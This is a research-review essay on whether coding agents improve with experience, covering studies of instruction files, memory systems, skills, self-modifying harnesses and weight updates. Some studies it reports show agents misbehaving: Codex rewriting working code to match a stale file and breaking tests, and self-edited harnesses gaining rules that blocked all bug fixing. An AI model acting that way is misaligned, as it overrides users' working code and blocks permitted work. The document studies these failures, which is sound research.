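Outdated conventions can do more harm than outdated paths. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed. In one, the file prescribed `print` for status messages while every module used `logging`. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

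Xu and Wu blame the way the harness delivers the two sources. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that commands hidden in a web page can't hijack them. Adding one sentence to the user's instruction file, giving existing code precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. However, they tested only projects where the file was outdated. In a team partway through replacing print with logging, the file is right and most of the code is old, so the same sentence would make the agent copy the old style.

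### Do instruction files help?

A correct line about the flag helps an agent that is about to run the payroll tests, but the evidence for instruction files as a whole is weaker. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task with the developers' file, with an agent-generated file, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average and the generated files lowered it by 2, but neither difference was statistically significant. Generated files also raised the cost by 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

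The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But the files' overviews of the code did not help agents find the relevant source files any sooner, presumably because agents are good at searching.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex repeat 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without one. With the file, its median running time was 29% lower and its median output 17% shorter. They looked over 50 of the results but did not test whether the code was correct. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) describes the results of controlled studies as mixed, and mentions work on agents' skills in which rules naming concrete commands or paths produced most of the gains.

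*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three projects and found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness, although a study of that size could easily miss an effect of ten points. Khatri read the near misses and found that agents had miswired a check, or retried after a failed login when the task called for refreshing the login in advance. An instruction file would not have supplied the missing skill. This agrees with Greenblatt's view that something other than memory was holding agents back.

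Khatri's study also includes a lesson much like the flag. The instruction file of opshin, a compiler, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt. This fell to 2.44 times when the file was always in its prompt, and to 1.67 when it could open the same text on demand. The average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri noticed this pattern afterwards, in five tasks, so it is only weak evidence.

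These studies suggest that an instruction file is a good place for short facts that most tasks need and that are slow to rediscover, and a poor place for overviews of the code. They provide little evidence about the knowledge that the third premise depends on, because typical files contain commands and conventions, not the reason a payment service waits eleven minutes. Supplying such unwritten facts might help more, as company material did on *TILES*.

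### Stored facts and playbooks

An instruction file takes up context in every session, so it has to stay short. A retrieval system keeps many more notes and loads only a few. *Mem0* (2025) presents a widely used design. After an exchange, a model extracts the facts worth keeping. For each one, the system finds the most similar stored facts, and the model decides whether to add the new fact, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. Later, the system converts a question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the stored facts with the closest embeddings.

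With this design, the model can correct a stale lesson if it comes up in a session that the payroll tests no longer need the flag. But the search may miss the lesson when it is needed. The next task may be "the overtime report shows the wrong total for part-time staff", which has little in common with a sentence about time zones, so the system may return three facts about part-time staff instead. The lesson becomes relevant only when the tests fail, and the agent then has to think of searching again, as it did in the refunds example.

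Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, maintains a playbook that grows after each task. One model call attempts the task, a second identifies what helped and what hurt, and a third turns the result into short new entries. Each entry includes counts of how often it helped or hurt. An ordinary program, rather than a model, merges the new entries, because a model that rewrites the whole playbook can discard most of it. In one experiment, such a rewrite shrank the playbook from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no playbook.

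In such a playbook, the flag would gain a helpful mark every time the tests passed. Once the team removed the flag, it would gain harmful marks and the entry could be dropped. But the counts are only reliable if the feedback is accurate. In the pyflow runs, the stale command appeared to succeed, so a playbook might well have marked it as helpful.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests memory systems on the histories of real projects, pairing each task with earlier tasks from the same project. Memory helped agents find the right place to edit and produce more correct solutions. It also made them fail some tasks that they solved without it, mainly because they reused memories without checking whether they still applied. Agents given the raw records of earlier runs took far fewer steps than agents using the memory systems.

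### Which lessons carry over to other projects

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, asked whether lessons from one kind of programming help with another. They ran GPT-5-mini on six coding benchmarks, from short puzzles to machine-learning research, and stored each attempt in four formats. On each benchmark, the agent could retrieve only memories from the other five, three at a time. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows the results and how the flag lesson might look in each format.

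| Format | What it keeps | The flag lesson in this format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 52.3% |
| Trajectory | Every command and its output | The test command without the flag, two failures, the command with the flag, no failures | 53.4% |
| Workflow | A goal and the steps that reached it | To check a payroll change, run the tests with --tz=UTC | 53.8% |
| Summary | What happened, and why it worked or failed | The overtime tests failed until the agent set the time zone | 54.6% |
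| Insight | A general lesson with no file names or details | Before treating a failing test as a bug, check whether it depends on the computer's settings | 56.0% |

More general memories helped more. Even within the insight format, the more general insights did slightly better than the more specific ones. The effects were small, though. The best gain, 3.7 points, is about 18 more tasks out of roughly 490. The 8.3-point gain on the smallest benchmark seems to be a single task out of twelve. Two open models gained 2.6 and 1.8 points.

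When Kim and colleagues examined the tasks that the agent solved only with memory, they found that just 5.5% of the benefit came from reusing an algorithm or strategy. The rest came largely from working habits, such as reading the evaluation script first, making small edits and writing a quick test. Detailed memories could mislead the agent. In one case it failed because it copied code from the record of a house-price task, including an argument that the installed version of a library rejected. It succeeded when it was instead given a general insight that told it to adapt to changes in the library. General insights could also mislead, as when advice on testing made the agent trust a superficial check of its own and miss part of the specification.

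The insight that transfers best between projects no longer contains the flag. An experienced programmer already knows that insight, and a later model may well know it from training. Someone joining the payroll team needs to know the flag itself. Raw records did badly here and well in *MemDev-Bench* because details help with later tasks in the same project but get in the way in other projects. *Memory Transfer Learning* is therefore good evidence that agents can pass on working habits in writing, but hardly any evidence about whether notes can replace months of experience with one codebase.

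### Skills

A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. The payroll team could write a skill for running its tests, with a script that sets the time zone. The agent would then only need to remember that the skill exists.

SkillLearnBench measures how well agents write skills for themselves. According to its *Leaderboard & Analysis*, six models each wrote skills for 20 tasks using four methods. Agents solved 10.2% of the test cases without a skill and 74.5% with skills written by people. With skills written by models, the four methods averaged between 27.3% and 31.1%. The best combination of model and method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the skill in one pass, reached 38.8%, about 45% of the way from the no-skill score to the human-skill score.

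Practice did not help much. In one method, the model tried the task, reviewed its own attempt and revised the skill several times. In another, a teacher with access to the human skills gave hints after each failure. SkillLearnBench concludes that outside feedback produces real gains and self-revision leads to drift. But self-feedback had the higher average, 31.1% against 27.5% for teacher feedback, and the round-by-round results come from one model on one category of task. Agents most often used the skills written by a fourth method, a structured pipeline, but those skills had the lowest average accuracy. Many of the skills worked on some versions of a task and failed on others. They lacked the central point of the task but weren't too narrow, since they did no worse on new versions than on the example the model had learned from.

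The 74.5% figure matters most for the second premise. With a few pages of text and no change to their weights, agents went from solving one case in ten to solving three in four. On these tasks, human-written text could supply much of what experience would. This supports Lambert and Mowshowitz on what notes can do, and Patel on what agents do when nobody writes the notes for them, since the models could not work out what was worth recording. Better models may reduce that shortfall. However, the benchmark is small. Skills also helped most on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow, and sometimes did harm on open-ended ones.

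### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Finally, the lesson can go in the harness. An engineer could change the program so that it adds --tz=UTC to every payroll test command, or rejects finished work until the tests have passed with that flag. The model can then no longer leave it out. The drawback is that the rule applies to every task. If a developer later asks the agent to fix the tests' dependence on the time zone, the harness will add the flag and the tests will pass, so the agent will find nothing to fix.

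Several recent methods let a model make such changes itself. The agent attempts a set of tasks, a model reads the records of what went wrong and edits the harness, and the cycle repeats. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (Tsinghua University, 2026) tested what happens when the kind of task changes. They used two methods, Meta-Harness and AHE (agentic harness engineering), to edit the prompt, logic and tools of Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness with a core of about 100 lines. They used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, throughout.

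The tasks came from three benchmarks: 50 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, 50 test-writing tasks from SWT-Bench and 30 new features from FeatureBench. Both methods worked well on one kind of task at a time. The bug-fixing score rose from 82.0% to 96.0% with AHE and 94.0% with Meta-Harness, and the test-writing score rose from 82.0% to 100% with both. The researchers then took the best harness for one kind of task, used the method to improve it on another kind for five more rounds, and measured it again on the first kind.

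| First kind of task | Second kind of task | Method | Score on the first kind, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Writing features | Meta-Harness | 94% | 32% |
| Bug fixing | Writing features | AHE | 96% | about 68% |
| Bug fixing | Writing tests | Meta-Harness | 94% | about 2% |
| Bug fixing | Writing tests | AHE | 96% | 0% |
| Writing tests | Writing features | Meta-Harness | 100% | 62% |

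Zhao and colleagues then studied 520 records of the agents' work and sorted the tasks that had gone from solved to failed by cause. Conflicting checks accounted for 87.1% of them, conflicting workflows for 8.2% and conflicting time-saving rules for 0.6%. The clearest conflict came from test-writing, where a correct answer changes only test files. The harness had acquired a rule rejecting any submission that changed other files, which made it impossible to fix bugs in the program.

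They also added one conflict at a time to the best bug-fixing harness. The rule about test files alone lowered its score from 96% to 0%. A workflow learned from feature-writing, which blocked commands that use the network, such as pip and git, lowered the score to 66% and more than tripled the time per task. The time-saving rules left the score at 96% but increased the time by 79%.

The samples are small, so one bug-fixing task is worth two percentage points and one feature task more than three. The experiments also used only one model. The methods improved the harness on the same tasks used for scoring, so the peaks of 94% and 100% are probably too high. That can't explain the falls to 32% and 68%, which are both well below the 82% the plain starting harness scored.

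### Why a system with fixed weights can forget

Catastrophic forgetting usually comes from changing weights, but it can also happen when a search adjusts the harness to raise a score. This happened in Zhao and colleagues' work, even though the model never changed. Each round kept changes that helped with the current tasks, regardless of their effect on old ones. All tasks shared the same prompt and final check, so a change made for one kind of task affected the others.

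A note about the payroll flag doesn't carry the same risk, because it concerns only one command. Forgetting in a harness is also much easier to undo than forgetting in a network. Someone can read the rule about test files, see why bug fixing fails, and delete the rule or go back to last week's version. Nobody can read and correct a few million altered weights in this way, short of restoring the whole network.

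The obvious remedy, which Zhao and colleagues did not test, is a separate harness for each kind of task. If the system always picked the right harness, this would prevent this kind of forgetting, because work on the test-writing harness would never change the bug-fixing one. Picking the right one is the difficult part. In an earlier version of the experiment, Meta-Harness produced something similar on its own, a branch in the code that required tests for test-writing tasks and source code for the others. But the branch identified test-writing tasks by a fixed phrase that appeared in all of them, and when the researchers reworded the tasks, Meta-Harness no longer produced such branches.

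A model could probably tell a request for tests from a bug report without relying on a fixed phrase, but a good bug fix usually comes with a new test, and neither specialised harness would suit a task that needs both. Separate harnesses would also keep a useful change to one, such as a better way of handling commands that time out, from reaching the others. A simpler safeguard, which programmers already use for ordinary code, is to rerun a sample of old tasks after every change to the harness and reject any change that lowers the score. This takes more computation with each kind of task added, and it protects only the abilities that the sample covers.

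## Whether experience on one coding task helps with the next

A developer who has fixed a hundred bugs in a complicated program should be better at fixing the next one than a newcomer. *SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) was designed to test whether the same is true of coding agents. It arranges 273 bug reports from eight open-source Python projects into one sequence per project, ordered by date and difficulty. Agents were to work through the sequences with and without a memory of their earlier attempts.

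The first runs failed because the standard grading program did not fit the rearranged tasks, which kept pass rates mostly below 8.5%. Agents with a memory did no better than agents without one, and sometimes slightly worse. The memories probably consisted mostly of failed attempts. Joshi and colleagues designed a better setup but left the main experiments for later.

Only 100 of their 273 tasks change a file that another task in the sequence also changes, and the fixes have little text in common. Fixing one bug may therefore not help an agent fix another in the same project. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of coding and other tasks with sequences built so that later tasks could reuse earlier work. Different memory designs scored almost alike on the ordinary sequences. So when an agent fails to improve over a sequence of tasks, it may be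 because the earlier tasks contain nothing useful for the later ones.

### How *Continual Learning Bench* measures gain

*Continual Learning Bench*, which Parth Asawa and colleagues published in June 2026, tries to rule this out. It has six domains: fixing bugs, querying a database, forecasting sales, monitoring radio signals, estimating patients' survival and playing poker. Each is a sequence of 12 to 120 problems that share a hidden regularity. The regularity had to be something a model could not know from training but could discover from experience and use later. Two or three specialists reviewed each domain.

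The database domain is the clearest example. An agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with cryptic column names and its own quirks, such as prices in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores the share of queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers the quirks can answer later questions with one or two queries. After question 20, a migration changes some of the tables, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

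For each system, Asawa and colleagues average the scores of its stateful runs (usually five) and subtract the score of a single stateless run. The difference is the gain. To compare domains, they divide it by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so its normalized gain is 0.25. A system that rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalized gain of 0.25. The formula therefore adjusts for strong models having less left to gain, although the last few points are often the hardest.

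The table shows nine of the twelve systems tested. The simplest kind keeps the model's whole history in its context. Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts, and ACE, which maintains a playbook, are the memory systems described earlier.

| System | Model | Normalized gain, six domains | Gain on bug fixing (of 19 points) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | +2.7 | $30 |
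| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | +0.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | +3.0 | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | +0.7 | $18 |
| Whole history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | +1.5 | $50 |
| Model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | +0.9 | $32 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | −0.8 | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | +1.6 | $63 |
| Whole history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −1.6 | $15 |

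On average, all of these systems improved with experience without any change to their weights, but even the best achieved only a quarter of the available improvement. The gains also varied widely between domains. Going by the raw scores, Sonnet with its whole history in context gained about 71% in sales forecasting and 3% in poker, so sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of its 25.4% average gain.

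Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost the most and gained little, but less clear for Mem0, which gained as much as plain context with the same model. The sequences are also short enough for most of the history to fit in the context window, so a memory system can do little except lose information. Years of project history would not fit.

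Some systems misused their experience. In sales forecasting, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, so it forecast flat sales for the next five years. It then decided this was too low and forecast growth of about 16% a year. Each time, it gave the latest result more weight than its whole earlier record. In poker, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) without experience, but only 115 when it kept notes on its opponents.

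### Nineteen bug fixes

The software domain consists of 19 real bug reports, nine from tablib, a library for handling tables, and then ten from tenacity, a library for retrying failed operations. The agent works in a terminal and may take up to 40 steps per bug. A correct fix scores

1 − (steps used − 1) / 40

and a failed one scores zero. An agent that submits a correct fix at its eleventh step gets 0.75. Asawa and colleagues intended the domain mainly as a test of efficiency, because an agent that remembers where the main code is and how to run the tests should need fewer steps.

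On average, the twelve systems gained almost nothing from experience, only 0.6 of 19 points, or about 6% of the possible improvement. Eight did better with experience and four did worse, including all three that used Gemini models. Two gained noticeably, including Sonnet with its whole history in context, which achieved about 23% of its possible improvement. That is close to its average over the six domains, although the paper calls its gain on this task minimal.

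These figures are uncertain because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless version only once. Five of the systems used GPT-5.4, and their scores without experience ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 points. Mem0 had the largest gain and the lowest of these starting scores. Its gain would be 1.7 points instead of 3.0 if measured against the 9.5 points that GPT-5.4 scored in the plain-context system. Some of the variation may come from differences between the harnesses, but a gain of less than about two points on this task is little evidence that experience helped.

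The gains may be small because the repositories are small. In the benchmark's example, the agent finds the faulty function with a single search, so remembering its location would save only a step or two. Remembering locations would save far more in the million-line projects of METR's first trial. Both libraries are also public, so the models may well have seen them in training, and this domain therefore fits poorly with the rule that a model should not already know what it is supposed to learn.

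Strong starting skill is a less convincing explanation, though it clearly matters on some benchmarks. According to *Skill Issue* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had almost no room to improve on SWE-smith, a popular set of coding tasks, yet it solved only 53% of tasks taken from three projects' merged changes. On the 19 bugs, systems without experience scored between 5.9 and 10.0 points, well below the maximum, but experience could not have earned them all the missing points. Even an expert has to read the code, edit it and submit the fix, and would score 17.1 at five steps per bug. A model that can't fix a certain bug also scores zero on it however well it knows the project, which is Greenblatt's point about confused agents.

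The sequences were also short. An agent had at most eight earlier tablib bugs to learn from, and then the project changed.

The database results are evidence against the remaining explanation, that the systems are generally unable to learn from this kind of work. Claude Code raised its score there from 8.2 to 22.1 out of 40, although it gained only 0.7 points on the bugs. It can evidently carry facts forward when they are hidden and most later questions depend on them. The flat result on the bugs is therefore most likely due to the repositories being small and familiar, but this is uncertain because there were so few bugs and only one baseline run.

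*Continual Learning Bench* has not yet tested any method that updates a model's weights, so it cannot show whether such methods would do better. Its public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026, with slightly revised averages and no model newer than Opus 4.7. A comparison with people was in preparation. Scores on Epoch AI's board game improved greatly between July and December, but it is unclear whether scores on this benchmark would show a similar improvement.

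### Choosing the right memory

In the payment example, the developer had the advantage of remembering the double charges when someone proposed instant refunds. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps an agent to see the right past task. They started from 1,100 coding tasks in 51 projects and used the links between bug reports and code changes to find 376 related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the original tasks, and the transcripts formed a pool of experience, whether or not the attempts succeeded.

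Five agents then attempted the related tasks twice, once with the closing summary of the most relevant past attempt, about 217 tokens long, and once without it. All five solved more tasks with the summary. The increase ranged from 1.1 percentage points for GLM-5 to 5.3 for Qwen3.5-plus, and Sonnet 4.5 rose from 19.7% to 23.4%. The cost per task fell for all five, from 67 to 55 cents for Sonnet.

In 113 of the 376 related tasks, however, the project's developers had fixed both problems with the same change, so the summary may have come close to describing the solution. That happens in real projects, but it is a much easier kind of reuse than in the refund example.

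In a smaller experiment with 99 of the tasks, Zhu, Wu and colleagues also let Sonnet 4.5 choose its own memories:

| What the agent could use | Tasks solved (of 99) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | $0.79 |
| All past transcripts, choosing for itself | 26 | $0.98 |
| The right past transcript | 27 | $0.77 |
| All past summaries, choosing for itself | 22 | $0.91 |
| The right past summary | 34 | $0.85 |

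When Sonnet chose among the summaries itself, it found the right one for only 36% of the tasks and did worse than with no memory. The right summary helped much more than the right full transcript, which averaged about 25,600 tokens. The summary didn't reduce the cost in this smaller set, so the savings are less certain than the gains in success. The eight extra tasks solved out of 99 could partly be luck, but the larger experiment also showed a gain.

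Dedicated retrieval systems did better than Sonnet's own choices but still often missed the right past task. Supermemory found it 60% of the time, and the agent solved 30 tasks using that system. Mem0 found it 39% of the time, and the agent solved 24 tasks, fewer than it solved without memory.

Even a useful lesson can lower performance if the system retrieves it for too many kinds of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a stream of code repairs in twelve rounds, with several recurring kinds of task. Its experiments held the learned skills fixed and varied only which kinds of task could retrieve them. This determined whether a skill that helped with one kind of task raised or lowered performance overall. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' harnesses, a rule learned from writing tests stopped the agent from fixing bugs.

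### Learning one project's habits

Knowing how a project's developers like things done can sometimes help an agent with its next task. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an agent these preferences from a project's history. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, attempts a past change without seeing how the developers made it. It then compares its attempt with the real change and updates a document of lessons about the project, such as which helper functions exist and where certain kinds of code belong.

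One experiment gave a coding agent lessons from 24 past changes to an internal repository of code for training AI models, then tested it on seven later changes. In the best of four setups, the overlap between the files the agent changed and those the developers changed rose from 61% to 80%, and the agent needed 57 steps instead of 72. Its changes were also shorter, at 69% longer than the developers' own compared with 159% without the lessons.

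In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in how parts of a program shared a random number generator. It edited the right file when it had the lessons, but an unrelated module when it didn't. With the lessons, it was a little like Naur's compiler team, who saw at once where an extension belonged.

The evidence is thin, though. The lessons raised average overlap from 68% to 78%, but the overlap of the agent without lessons ranged from 61% to 72% across the four setups, even though it had the same information in each. Two AI judges that compared the results only slightly preferred the agent with lessons in the best setups, and preferred the agent without them in the worst. In the setup with a detailed breakdown, the lessons brought the code's logic closer to the developers' but did not improve its style. Li, Xu and colleagues compared each change with the developers' own but did not report whether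 the code worked.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, studied the more common case, in which nobody shows the agent the right answer. After each of 30 sessions, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 reviewed its own work and proposed changes to its instructions and tools. The researchers tested eleven changes from these proposals and one of their own on later issues from the same projects. Each test had five sessions with the change and five without.

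In seven of the thirteen tests, the problem the change was meant to prevent came up often enough to judge the result. Two changes removed the repeated work entirely, one reduced it, and four made no difference. One success closely resembles the payroll flag. The SymPy project runs its tests with its own program, bin/test, and the usual tool, pytest, wasn't installed. All five sessions without the lesson tried pytest first, but none did when CLAUDE.md included one line about bin/test.

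The notes that failed to help were mostly lists of tests that were already broken before the agent changed anything. Later sessions ran into broken tests that were not on the lists, so they still had to check whether their own edits were to blame. One list included an instruction to treat any unlisted failure as the agent's own fault. On an unrelated issue, four of five sessions with this list made the extra check, while no session without it did.

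Task success barely changed, differing by at most one session out of five in every test. Even the successful SymPy change made sessions slower, raising the median time from 88 to 156 seconds. The file also included an instruction to run style checks before finishing. So a strong recent model can learn from its own sessions to avoid a specific mistake, but in these tests this did not make it a noticeably better programmer.

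### From one research task to the next

Machine-learning research is also software work, and its tasks give quick feedback. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had five agents build predictive models in sequences of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting traffic on one network of road sensors and then on another. Each task lasted 30 minutes. In the stateful runs, the agent kept its session, files and code from one task to the next.

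The agent received one score for its final solution and another for how quickly it found good ones. The speed score is the average, over the 30 minutes, of the best result so far. Suppose an agent scores zero for ten minutes, then finds a solution worth 80 points and never improves on it. Its average is 80 × 20/30, or about 53. If experience lets it find the same solution after three minutes, its average rises to 72, although the final solution is no better.

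That is close to what happened. Kept experience raised the speed score of all five agents, but only one agent's final results improved much:

| Agent | Gain in speed score | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Kimi K3 reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. At its usual final score of about 73, that head start alone would be worth about 22 points, equal to its whole gain in speed. Agents with experience led by 24 points on average after a quarter of the time, but the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points by the deadline. Experience mostly saved the agents time getting started, and Qin and colleagues found no general sign that they searched better afterwards.

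To test whether the content of the experience mattered, Qin and colleagues had agents write cards summarising earlier experiments, then gave fresh agents the relevant cards, cards from an unrelated sequence, or no cards. Compared with the unrelated cards, the relevant ones gave three of four models better first solutions but slowed their search, and had the opposite effects on the fourth. Final results barely differed for three models and were worse for the fourth. In some runs, a very specific card led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

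Most of the comparisons are single runs, and the 30-minute limit is short. When Qin and colleagues varied the time limit for GPT-5.6 Sol on one sequence, the gains in speed and final score from experience shrank as the limit rose from 15 minutes to an hour. Such gains are useful to an agent with little time, but an experienced developer's advantage should grow when a task needs days of careful design, which these tasks can't test.

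### Where experience helps

Across these studies, experience saves time more reliably than it makes new tasks solvable. This suggests that a lack of experience leaves agents behind an experienced developer but doesn't cap what they can do. Agents without experience usually found the test program, the database quirk or a workable model eventually, but they took more steps and time. The clearest exception is Zhu, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where the right summary let agents solve more tasks, though some of those summaries may have nearly given away the answer.

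The gains are larger when the later task depends on a detail the agent can't quickly look up, as with the database that stores prices in cents, and when something also picks out the right lesson from earlier work. In *SWE Context Bench*, the researchers' links between tasks identified the lesson, and in *Learning to Commit*, the developers' own changes did. When the agent chose its own summaries or reviewed its own sessions, it often kept or retrieved the wrong thing.

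Choosing lessons by their results can replace some of this help. *XRepoSkill* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same issue to find where they diverged. It kept a rule only if the behaviour was associated with success and recurred in several projects. The rules raised the success rate by 10.3 percentage points on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, and none of the lessons came from the test projects. The method needs many attempts at the same issue, including some that succeed, so it is better at finding good general habits than at learning facts specific to one project, such as why one bank needs an eleven-minute delay.

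How a model's strength affects the benefit it gets from experience is harder to judge. In Qin and colleagues' study, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained less in their final scores than the older models from the same companies. In *ContinualSkillBench*, which links 100 subtasks in each of five domains, working through them in order also generally helped, but the gain varied a good deal between models. A stronger model may need less experience for tasks of this size. It is unknown whether that would still be true after months on a large private codebase, because no agent in the studies with real code worked through more than a few dozen tasks in a row on one project.

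## Writing experience into the weights

An agent can use a note only if it finds and reads it. A change to the weights needs no search, because the model uses its weights in everything it does. The change also takes up no room in the context window, whereas a model must process the same notes again in every session, as Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*. The drawback is that a change meant for the payroll program is also used in all the model's other work.

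### Why training on a day's work does badly

The obvious method is to take the payroll agent's transcript at the end of the day and continue pretraining on it, so that the weights get better at predicting each token. This teaches the model very little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on short factual passages and then asked it questions with the passages removed. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% before training. A transcript is probably worse training material than a passage, because much of it is tool output and failed attempts, which the model learns to predict along with the repair.

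Training harder on the same text causes a different problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which new updates damage a model's general abilities. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that what a model learns from one user is small in amount and narrow in subject, which makes this damage more likely when updates are repeated. Researchers showed in 1989 that successive updates to shared weights could overwrite earlier knowledge, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

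A toy model with three weights, s, a and b, shows the cause. Its output is s + a on an old task, where the correct answer is 2, and s + b on a new task, where the correct answer is 5. Training changes the two weights in a sum by equal amounts, because they affect the error equally.

| Stage | s | a | b | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
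| After training on the old task | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new task alone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| If only b had changed | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

In the third row, the model has learned the new task and forgotten the old one. The training data contained no examples of the old task, so it gave no sign of the forgetting. The last row shows that three weights were enough for both tasks.

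One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) found that replay nearly eliminated forgetting in a model with two billion weights. Replay requires storing the old examples, and Lin and colleagues object that this store has to grow with the model's experience. Current models also go through several stages of training, and a replay set would have to protect the results of all of them. The other remedy is to change only weights that the old tasks hardly use, as in the last row.

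### Low-rank adapters

Most of the methods below can store what they learn in an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside the frozen originals. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries. The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves them alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + α · B · A

Here B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and α is a scaling factor. Together B and A have 65,536 entries, 256 times fewer than W. Their product has the same dimensions as W, but each of its rows is a mixture of A's eight rows. The adapter can therefore change the layer's behaviour in only eight independent ways, and this number is called its rank.

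A team could keep one adapter for the payroll program and another for the website, and remove either without harming the original model. But an adapter affects the model's response to every input while it is switched on. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on a stream of new facts, its score on older questions fell by 71% with an adapter and by 89% when training could change all the weights.

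### Training on self-written notes

Zweiger and colleagues' method, SEAL, has the model rewrite its material before training on it. In an inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, and trains an adapter on the list and the passage. It then answers questions without the passage. In an outer loop, its score on those questions is the reward. In each of two rounds, the researchers sampled five lists for each of 50 passages and trained the model to write more lists like the best ones.

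| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The gain is large, but it is in how well the model stores the passages in its weights. Zweiger and colleagues chose these passages because the model could already understand them when they were in its context.

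Their other experiment comes closer to adding an ability. A model with one billion weights tried to solve visual puzzles from a few worked examples. With the examples in its context, it solved none. When it trained an adapter on variations of the examples, using settings it had learned to choose, 72.5% of its attempts succeeded. The researchers already knew that this kind of training could solve the eight test puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about puzzles in general. But the experiment shows that changing the weights can help more than putting the same examples in context, at least in a weak model.

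SEAL is slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to test one list. The model also forgets, as its scores on earlier passages declined when it trained on later ones.

### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to make updates that behave like the last row of the toy table. Their model had 1.3 billion weights, and one layer in the middle was a memory of a million slots, each with trainable numbers. For each token, the model reads only a few dozen to about a hundred slots.

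Training on a new fact should change the slots that matter for this fact and for little else. The method scores each slot with a formula that search engines use to find a document's characteristic words:

score = (share of this batch's reads that go to the slot) × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

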